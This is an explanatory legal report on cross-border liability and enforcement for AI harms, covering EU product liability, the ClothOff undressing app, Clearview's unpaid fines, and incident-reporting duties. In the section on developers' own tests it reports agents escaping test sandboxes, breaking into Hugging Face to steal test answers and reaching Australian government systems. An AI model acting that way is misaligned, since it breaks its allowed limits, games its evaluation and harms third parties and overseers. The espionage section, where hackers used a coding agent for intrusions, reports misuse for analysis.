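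Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Sweden planned to apply its law from 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

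When a country is late in putting a directive into national law, victims can suffer, because they generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Until the country passes that law, they have to rely on the old national rules, which judges should interpret in line with the directive where the wording allows.

National versions also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland does not let companies escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany mostly does.

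### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left to national law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive to help victims with fault claims. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. After negotiators failed to agree, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and it formally withdrew it that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

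Harms outside the Product Liability Directive therefore fall mainly under each country's fault rules, apart from special regimes such as the GDPR's right to compensation. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have simplified claims by, for example, job applicants who suffer discrimination by an AI system, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025). Without that help, an applicant may have to prove what two foreign companies did wrong if the developer and the deployer are both abroad.

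Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive already makes manufacturers liable when AI injures someone, as it does for the charger, while the AI Act is meant to prevent harm, not to compensate victims. A new law would matter most for the harms that the directive leaves out and for accidents during testing, which van Sparrentak also wants to cover. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

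### How contracts shift risk to the deployer

Developers try to limit their liability through their contracts with deployers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics, examined this in its July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which does not bind any court. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing liability between companies. For instance, a model developer may refuse liability for a customer's use of the model and make the customer responsible for testing and supervising it.

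EM Law (2026) lists terms that AI suppliers commonly use. Under these terms, the supplier does not promise that the system is free of errors or suits the customer's needs, and the customer accepts sole responsibility for checking its output. In English law, such terms between businesses may have to pass a test of reasonableness, but the test generally does not apply to two foreign companies whose only link to England is that they chose its law for their contract.

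The developer's terms do not bind a victim who never agreed to them. Under Article 15 of the European Union's directive, no contract can limit liability towards the injured person, even if she accepted the terms of service herself. The contract between the companies affects only which of them finally bears the loss. A company that has compensated the victim can seek repayment from the others under national law, and the developer can then rely on its terms.

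In England, an injured person who is not a party to the contract would mostly have to rely on negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless its acts were unforeseeable. Liability for deliberate misuse by someone else is much less likely, especially for a general-purpose model.

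English product liability law would rarely help claimants because it mostly leaves out standalone software. Clyde & Co explain that a smart fridge may count as a product, while a standalone AI program probably does not. By the same logic, a British family could probably bring a product claim over a talking toy bear but not over a companion app.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act moves regulatory duties from one company to another. A deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it does one of three things:

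- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would meet the third condition. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it may still have to help the new provider. Companies can agree to divide the duties differently only when nothing but the name on the product has changed.

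Article 25 of the EU AI Act can affect a victim's claim, though it does not decide who compensates her. If a company takes on the provider's duties and breaks a safety rule meant to prevent her injury, courts presume its product was defective. The original developer may also remain liable as a component maker. Many of the duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

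### A worked example with an insolvent app company

In an invented case, a woman in Ghent, Belgium, asks a health app about her heart medicine and falls seriously ill after following its answer. A Singapore company runs the app on a model from an American developer. Her losses total 100,000 euros: 25,000 in treatment costs, 45,000 in lost earnings and 30,000 for pain and suffering. The Singapore company is insolvent and uninsured, and its creditors receive 4 cents for every euro they are owed.

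Assume that a Belgian court has jurisdiction over every defendant, that Belgium has adopted the directive, and that she can collect from any company with money. The developer's representative in the EU has 20,000 euros.

| Claim | What she must establish | What she can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, against the app company | It broke its promises | €4,000 |
| Product liability, against the app company | The app was defective | €4,000 |
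| Product liability, against the developer | The model made the app defective | €100,000 |
| Product liability, against the developer's representative | The same, and that the directive covers this representative | €20,000 |
| Product liability, against the app store | It appeared to be the seller and failed to name a liable company in the EU | €100,000, but the claim will probably fail |
| Fault, against the developer | Its carelessness caused her illness | €100,000 |

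She can't recover more than 100,000 euros in total. Her best claim is against the developer for product liability, because she doesn't have to prove carelessness and the developer can pay.

Suppose the developer pays her in full. Its contract requires the app company to reimburse it for such claims, so it claims 100,000 euros in the app company's insolvency, receives 4,000 and bears the other 96,000 itself. Such a term protects the developer only as far as the customer's money or insurance can cover the claim, so developers have a reason to check both before they sell access to a model.

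The developer owes nothing under the directive if it proves that the app company caused the defect, for example by instructing the model never to suggest seeing a doctor. The claimant may then be left with 4,000 euros. Her own fault can also reduce the award. If she had ignored a pharmacist's warning and the judge took off 20%, the developer would owe her 80,000 euros.

### Would a compensation fund help?

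The directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims who can't recover from anyone liable, preferably without public money. In the version where the developer does not pay, a Belgian fund could cover the woman's remaining loss of 96,000 euros.

Private insurance can pay victims without first settling which company in a long supply chain was to blame. But some countries have weak courts or insurance markets, so a victim's chances of compensation depend heavily on where she lives. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers whether pooled compensation could work across borders. It looks for further models in vaccine injury programmes and nuclear accident treaties, but does not propose a specific fund.

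Cost is a serious problem because AI injuries may come in clusters. A fund with an income of 50 million euros a year could compensate 500 people a year for losses as large as the Ghent woman's. If one flaw in a popular model injured 5,000 people through hundreds of apps, compensating them would take 500 million euros, or ten years of the fund's income. Clyde & Co warn insurers that claims could build up in this way. Governments could promise to cover the shortfall, but Tran questions whether public money should underwrite private technological risk when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines.

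A compensation fund would still have to establish causation. Some vaccine programmes presume that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. Such a list would be much harder to write for chatbots. For the Belgian man who died after talking to the chatbot Eliza, a fund would have to decide how much his earlier difficulties contributed to his death. A strict standard of proof would exclude many real victims, while a loose one would make the fund pay for harm that AI did not cause.

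The third objection is moral hazard, meaning that companies may take less care if someone else pays for their mistakes. If every developer paid the same contribution, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. The fund could charge riskier companies more and reclaim its payments from whoever was responsible. Reclaiming payments would bring back the argument over blame, but only after the victim had been paid.

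A fund would be easier to defend if it covered only deaths and physical injuries, and paid only when no liable company can. EU countries already have bodies that compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. But motor insurance is compulsory, and cars have number plates. Collecting contributions from foreign AI companies would first require knowing which of them offer apps in the country and having the power to make them pay.

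## What if the deployer is hidden, hostile or the developer itself?

Rules on jurisdiction and liability are easiest to apply when one known company built the AI model and another known company offers the public a system that uses it. Some incidents don't fit that description. The operators of ClothOff, an app that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, hide their identities. In an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, the deployer was allegedly a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had got into other organisations' computers during tests that involved no customer.

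### ClothOff's hidden operators

In September 2023, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app called ClothOff to make fake nude pictures of about twenty girls, some as young as 11. A Spanish youth court later put 15 minors on probation for a year. The court had jurisdiction over the minors because they lived in Spain, but the people who ran the app were outside Spain.

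A 17-year-old from New Jersey alleges that a classmate used ClothOff in 2023 to digitally undress her in a beach photo from Instagram, according to Indicator. Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025) reports that she and her parents sued ClothOff in federal court in New Jersey. Earlier lawsuits over such images had mostly targeted the people who made and shared them, though San Francisco sued 16 websites that offer undressing tools.

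Indicator reports that the New Jersey complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed and run ClothOff. The Guardian had traced the app to the same two people in 2024. One of them denied any connection with it, and no court is known to have found that either of them runs it. The defendants have been difficult to find, and John Langford, one of the teenager's lawyers, says in TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight* that the operation may be part of a larger global network.

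Other companies have made ClothOff harder to reach. Both major app stores removed it and most social platforms banned it, but it remained available on the web and through the messaging service Telegram. ClothOff also collected some of its money through accounts on G2A, a large video game marketplace, by disguising the sales as gaming downloads. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) exposed the arrangement, and G2A then suspended the sellers. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the British Virgin Islands company to stop using Italians' personal data.

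The operators could have stopped the harm at any time. If they are in Minsk, Belarus has the most direct power over them, because its police can search their homes and seize their computers. The British Virgin Islands can close the registered company, but that might achieve little, since the operators could register another elsewhere. Spain and the United States have victims and evidence. The United States also has power over the app stores, which can reduce the number of users even if nobody finds the operators.

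### What an open-weight developer can do

The public record does not show which model ClothOff uses. The Spanish case involves two countries if ClothOff's operators in Belarus trained their own model, and three if they adapted an open-weight model from another country. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the London company Stability AI released in 2022, shows what the developer of an open-weight model could do.

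OpenAI could cut off FoloToy because OpenAI ran the model itself, but the developer of an open-weight model normally has no account to close and no customer contract to enforce.

If the model has a licence, it may prohibit the harmful use. GPT-J, the model behind the Chai app, has a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use, but the first Stable Diffusion licence prohibited using the model to harm minors. To sue over a breach, the developer would have to identify the operator, show that the app ran on its model and find a court with jurisdiction, and winning would not disable the operator's copy.

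The developer has more control before release than after. For the second version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data, which makes a model worse at generating nudity. Other people can train the ability back in, and the first version was already in circulation. A government in the developer's country could order the developer to take down the official download page, but that would not remove every copy.

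One can argue that open-weight developers should be held responsible because release is their last real chance to prevent misuse, and undressing images are a foreseeable misuse. The counterargument is that the same model has many lawful users, and that a stranger who retrains it for abuse has done more to cause the harm. It seems fair to judge a developer by the precautions it took before release rather than by its failure to stop an app it could not see. The EU's new ban on undressing tools fits the app's operators better, because it applies to AI systems even when they run on open-source models.

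### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations around the world. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80 to 90% of the work, and said with "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

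Anthropic did not name the targets, so outsiders can't count the countries involved in each attack. If the attribution is right, an attack on a French bank would involve three countries, with a French victim, an American developer and a Chinese deployer, while an attack on an American company would involve two.

The company noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts it had identified, warned affected organisations and contacted authorities it did not name. The targets' governments therefore depended on a foreign company to notice the campaign and report it.

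The claim that China sponsored the group is a credible allegation from one company, Anthropic, based on its own investigation. No court has made that finding. Anthropic's public report left out the technical details, such as internet addresses, that other investigators would need to check the claim, and security researchers criticised the omission. Anthropic could see what the hackers asked its model to do, which is better evidence than most outsiders have, but it could not search an office in China or question anyone there.

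Anthropic was best placed to stop this use of its model, and the United States had power over Anthropic. The company already refused to offer Claude in China, but terms of service do little against customers who lie about who they are. The hackers could also switch to an open-weight model, and its developer would have no way to cut off their access.

Only China had direct power over hackers on its territory, and it had little reason to act if they were working on its behalf. A victim who sued the Chinese state would face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally may not judge another country's government. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The exception to immunity for wrongs committed in the United States did not apply because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad.

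A government could hold China responsible under international law and respond with, for example, sanctions, but it would generally have to show that the hackers were a state body or acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The term "state-sponsored" is looser than this test, and money or training from the state may not be enough alone to meet it.

### When a developer's own tests reach other organisations

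In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped the restricted test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype that it never intended to release.

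Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, says the company found such access in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April.

OpenAI reviewed its older tests and found that its agents had also reached Australian government systems in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) lists four agencies.

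| Company | Organisation | Country | What its agents reached, by the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | United States | Production database holding the test answers |
| OpenAI | Account holders on four other services | Not stated | One account on each service |
| OpenAI | Services Australia | Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate Medicare statistics |
| OpenAI | Victorian Department of Health | Australia | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
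| OpenAI | New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Australia | Settings, logs and website data |
| OpenAI | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Australia | Statistics that appear to have been public |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Not stated | Unauthorised access |

In all of these cases the company was both developer and deployer, so the Australian cases involve two countries. The break-in at Hugging Face, which Tech Policy Press calls an American platform, was mainly a domestic US matter, although it also affected customers in the EU. Without knowing where Anthropic's three organisations are, one can't say whether those incidents crossed a border.

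The seriousness of the Australian events is also disputed. OpenAI says it asked a model to find out what the government spent on skin medicines in Victorian communities, and that the model took steps the company had not authorised when it had trouble finding the figures. But The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that the Medicare portal's code sent guests' queries to a part of the system that required no login. If so, the agent may only have followed the site's own instructions. OpenAI later said the model had also run commands and retrieved credentials, which sounds more like an intrusion, but neither side has released the activity logs. OpenAI says its agents did not access individual records at any of the four agencies. If nobody suffered a loss, some of these events may be hazards rather than incidents.

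OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. A monitoring tool had warned it of suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion. The Australian agencies had less chance to react, because OpenAI discovered the June activity only in mid-August and first told the government on 10 September.

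The United States had direct power over both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, demanded documents from both companies in October. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

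Australia had the affected computers but not OpenAI's staff or test records. Its government ordered a review and accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One result may be a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a prosecutor might only have to show that the company did too little to stop its agent. That could matter because hacking laws usually require a person who intended the access, and OpenAI says the incident was unintentional.

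### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It soon asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

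In October, Euronews reported that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic such requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected EU-based organisations.

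Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but opening one would not mean that either company had broken the law.

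### Does the research exemption cover an escaped model?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to this kind of testing. He called it a stretch to say that an agent's escape counts as putting it into service.

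A Commission official read the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading of "put into service" is the stronger one. The Act defines the phrase as supplying a system for its intended purpose, and stealing test answers was not a purpose OpenAI intended. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing also refers to the system's intended purpose and describes a planned trial outside the laboratory rather than an accident.

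The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from a model's development. The Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among those risks, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

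This argument works best for a model that was already on the EU market. OpenAI described only one of the two models as "pre-release". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, OpenAI had continuing duties for it and could not so easily rely on the exemption in Article 2(8), which fits the internal prototype much better. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident.

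Developers have to test models for dangerous abilities before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and heavy regulation could discourage this testing. But a broad exemption for testing would mean that a company had fewer EU obligations for a powerful model it used only internally than for a weaker one it sold, even if the internal model broke into a European company. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If a court disagreed, European authorities would have to rely on general laws against hacking, and on American help to obtain the test records.

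## Can a fine or court order be enforced against a company abroad?

A regulator can usually collect a fine from a foreign company only if the company pays voluntarily or has money in the regulator's own country. Four EU countries have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, almost 96 million euros, and there is no sign that it has paid any of it. Foreign courts are more likely to enforce a judgment that compensates a victim. But the main treaty on such judgments excludes privacy and defamation, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

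### Why courts refuse foreign fines

Under the "revenue rule", courts commonly refuse to collect another country's taxes, fines or penalties. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the test is whether the foreign law compensates individuals or punishes on behalf of the state. GDPR fines are meant to deter, so they count as punishment.

Compensation is treated differently from fines. Wyrick Robbins, an American law firm, says a European who wins damages under the GDPR might be able to enforce the judgment in American courts, even against a company with no European office. A court where the company has assets would first have to recognize the judgment, meaning accept it as binding. That court normally doesn't retry the case, but it may check whether the foreign court had jurisdiction and whether the company received proper notice. In a three-country incident, the claimant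 may have to do this twice, once where the deployer has assets and once where the developer does.

Regulators can do little to help each other collect fines. *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2026) drew on questionnaire answers from 18 data protection authorities and found no mechanism for enforcing their decisions in countries outside the EU's system. France's authority can investigate on behalf of a foreign counterpart only under a binding treaty. Kastlová recommends treaties on mutual recognition or enforcement assistance. Competition authorities already have agreements under which they help each other investigate.

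### What the Hague Judgments Convention covers

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires courts in participating countries to enforce each other's civil and commercial judgments without reconsidering the merits. According to HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement*, it binds every EU member state except Denmark, along with Ukraine, Uruguay and, since July 2025, the UK. Albania, Montenegro and Andorra joined in 2026. The list of participating countries, last updated in May 2025, does not include Canada, South Korea, Singapore or China.

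The UK's *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024) reproduce the text. Several of its exclusions matter for AI incidents:

- administrative matters, which include regulators' fines;
- privacy and defamation, which cover fake nudes and false statements by chatbots;
- intellectual property, which covers copyright claims over training data;
- the activities of armed forces and law enforcement;
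- interim measures of protection.

The convention covers compensation for death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, but the judgment must also meet one of a list of conditions. The condition for injuries requires that the act or omission directly causing the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a Lisbon court awarded damages to a man poisoned after following a foreign chatbot's advice, the company could argue that the relevant acts were designing and running the chatbot, which it did abroad. He could reply that the chatbot gave the dangerous answer in Lisbon. It is uncertain which argument would succeed.

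A judgment also qualifies for enforcement if the company argued the merits without contesting jurisdiction when it could have done so, or if the claim arose from the activities of its local branch. A subsidiary doesn't count as a branch, because it is a separate legal person. A judgment on a contract can qualify if the company was supposed to perform the contract in the court's country, unless its business there clearly lacked a purposeful and substantial connection to that country. A user with a contract may therefore find it easier to enforce a judgment than a bystander injured by the same system.

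Even then, a court may refuse to enforce a judgment that is manifestly incompatible with its country's public policy, or the part of an award that punishes the company instead of compensating the victim. Where the convention doesn't apply, whether the victim can enforce the judgment depends on the law of the country where the company has its assets.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview's customers, now mainly police and security agencies, search its collection of photographs by face. The fines against Clearview show how much a regulator can achieve against a company with no assets in Europe to seize.

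| Country | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million, 2022 | The consulate in New York got no reply, and state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm |
| UK | £7.5 million, May 2022 | Clearview appealed, and the case continues |
| Greece | €20 million, July 2022 | The consulate in New York could not deliver the notice |
| France | €20 million, October 2022 | Clearview sent no proof of compliance, so the authority added €5.2 million in April 2023 |
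| Netherlands | €30.5 million, 2024 | Clearview made no formal objection, and the authority began investigating its directors |

*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines by April 2025 and appeared not to have deleted Europeans' data. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said the fines were still unpaid, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Clearview's chief legal officer said in 2024 that the company has no office or customers in the EU and does nothing there that would bring it under the GDPR.

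Greek officials told Solomon that they had imposed the maximum fine to "name and shame" Clearview and did not expect to collect it. The Dutch authority did not expect payment either, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Clearview €30.5m for database* (2024). Publicity may discourage other companies or potential customers, but it does little for people whose faces are still in the database.

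American claimants had more leverage because they could use courts with direct power over Clearview. The company settled a class action over its data scraping in March 2025, and an earlier settlement with civil liberties campaigners led it to give up most of its private customers.

The European campaign group noyb is now trying criminal law. In October 2025 it asked Austrian prosecutors to pursue Clearview and its managers under an Austrian law that makes some data protection breaches crimes. If prosecutors accept the case, a manager who travels to Europe could risk arrest, even if the company keeps all its money in the United States. That would put pressure on managers, who are not affected by a fine on the company, but prosecutors would still have to prove a crime.

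### The British case on Clearview

Clearview challenged the British fine in court, and the dispute so far has been about whether UK law applies to the company. In 2023 a first-instance tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal mostly reversed this in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's use of the data is related to monitoring UK residents' behaviour, and that working for foreign police and governments does not exempt the company.

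The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment is publicly known. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three disputed questions: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. The article's account of Clearview's position comes from Privacy International, which opposes the company in the case.

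Whether a regulator can act against a developer because of what its foreign customers do matters most in three-country incidents. If a police force in Mexico used Clearview to identify a woman in Leeds, the developer would be in the United States, the deployer in Mexico and the person affected in the UK. On the Upper Tribunal's reading, the UK regulator could act against Clearview. Clearview says this would interfere with the work of other states.

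Even if the regulator won completely, it would not collect any money immediately. The case would return to the first-instance tribunal, which has not yet decided whether the fine was justified. If it upheld the fine, the regulator would then have the same difficulty collecting it as the Greek and French regulators.

### Italy's penalties and the Amsterdam order

Italy fined OpenAI 15 million euros in November 2024 over ChatGPT. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the court held that the Italian authority that issued the fine lacked the legal power to decide the case. The ruling did not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches.

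OpenAI had no EU establishment when a data breach exposed the titles of some users' chats in March 2023, but it set up its European headquarters in Ireland before Italy fined it. If such a move can take a case away from the regulator that investigated it, companies have a reason to choose their European base during an investigation. The Irish authority could still act, but it would have to repeat much of the Italian investigation.

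Italy also fined Luka, Replika's maker, 5 million euros in 2025. It is unclear whether Luka has paid or appealed. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek to stop using Italians' personal data, rather than fining it. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The outcome of any appeal is also unclear.

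A company that kept breaking the Amsterdam order over Grok's sexual images would owe 100,000 euros a day and reach its 10 million euro cap in 100 days. Nobody has publicly reported that any of these penalties became due or that any company paid one. The deepfakes that Wired found on Grok.com in June do not establish whether a company broke the order, because the ban on undressing images protects only residents of the Netherlands.

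Under Dutch law, penalties for breaching a court order go to the party that won the order, so Offlimits would have to prove a breach and start collecting. EU rules would let it collect from XIUC in Dublin once a Dutch court had fixed the total. Collecting from xAI in California would be harder, because an American court might treat the money as a penalty rather than compensation.

### Tools that work without the other country's help

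Governments can put pressure on a foreign company by targeting anything it has or needs that is within their reach. Each method has drawbacks, often for people who did nothing wrong.

| Tool | Example | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Local assets | Brazil's Supreme Court took money from accounts of X and its sister company Starlink, 2024 | Starlink had not committed the breaches |
| Blocking | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok | Lawful users lose the service too |
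| App stores | DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, January 2025 | People could still look for the service on the web |
| Payment services | G2A suspended sellers who collected money for ClothOff | Operators can disguise their sales elsewhere |
| Market ban | Italy banned ChatGPT until OpenAI promised more privacy controls, 2023 | Italians lost a useful product for about a month |
| Cutting off a customer | OpenAI suspended FoloToy | A private company decides, and families who bought the toys lose a function they paid for |

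The Brazilian case, which concerned social media accounts and not AI, shows how effective freezing accounts and blocking a service can be in combination. X had closed its Brazilian office and refused to obey court orders. The court froze Starlink's accounts and, at the end of August 2024, blocked X nationwide, cutting off roughly 20 million people. It restored access in October, after X had paid its fines and named a local representative.

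X had users in Brazil to lose, but Clearview has no European customers, so the same measures would barely hurt it. The Dutch authority has instead warned Dutch organisations that they risk penalties if they use Clearview. This keeps the product out of the Netherlands but does not stop foreign police from searching for Dutch faces.

A fine or court order is much easier to enforce against a company with a large local subsidiary. Experts told Solomon that the EU can hold companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta to account because they have an established presence there. But strict enforcement could encourage smaller companies to avoid setting up in Europe while still serving Europeans online.

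### American resistance to foreign orders

The US government has increasingly opposed foreign regulation of American technology companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated the number of Grok images.

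The SPEECH Act of 2010, a US shield law, stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet First Amendment standards, as ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, explains. An American court might therefore refuse to enforce an Irish judgment against an American developer over a chatbot's false accusation.

Newer proposals that go further grew out of a dispute between Ofcom and the American message board 4chan, which refused to comply with the UK's Online Safety Act. A Wyoming bill, the GRANITE Act, would have barred the state's courts from enforcing foreign censorship judgments and let people sue foreign governments, but it failed in March (LegiList, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026). Representative Michael Rulli introduced a federal version on 27 August 2026 (Byrne, *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*, 2026). A September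 bill announced by Representative Davidson's office would also let Americans sue foreign regulators in American courts. Neither federal bill is known to have passed.

Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, argues that a foreign threat can chill speech even if it would be very hard to enforce. A small website may remove lawful posts because it can't afford to find out whether a fine is collectable. Supporters also appeal to sovereignty. Americans have no vote in Britain, yet Davidson's office says Ofcom had sent 197 formal information requests to businesses with American addresses by April 2026. ITIF complains that such companies have no recourse at home and must comply, pay or limit their business.

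Regulators reply that they are protecting people in their own countries. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act requires services to protect users in the UK, not elsewhere, and the European Commission says its rules apply to every company active in the EU, whatever its nationality. John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner, said after the Clearview ruling that foreign organisations must answer for technologies that affect people's rights in the UK.

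The free-speech argument is strong when a regulator wants an American website to remove an opinion that is lawful in America. It is much weaker for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Publishing such images has also been a federal crime in the United States since 2025.

The bills would make little difference to the collection of foreign fines, which American courts already generally refuse to enforce. The right to sue would matter more. Foreign governments can usually claim immunity in American courts, but Reason (2026) reports that a federal law could remove that protection in censorship cases. Ofcom could then be sued for damages in the United States for trying to enforce British law, and other countries might respond by letting their citizens sue American regulators.

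## Which authority must be told of a serious incident?

No AI law requires a company to report a serious incident to every country where people were hurt. Under the EU's rules, companies report to the member state where the incident occurred or to the European Commission's AI Office. Under California's law, they report to a state emergency agency. Many other countries don't require companies that build general-purpose models to report serious incidents. If an American model in an Irish product contributed to deaths in France and Kenya, Kenya might receive no report.

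### The main duties

A serious incident is one severe enough to trigger a legal duty to report it, and each law sets its own threshold. The table shows the rules as of December 2026. The two American laws define a "frontier" model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Law and status | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Threshold | Does harm abroad count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
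| EU AI Act, Article 73 (no practical effect until December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law | Only in other member states |
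| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Similar harms, caused directly or indirectly by the model | Unclear outside the EU |
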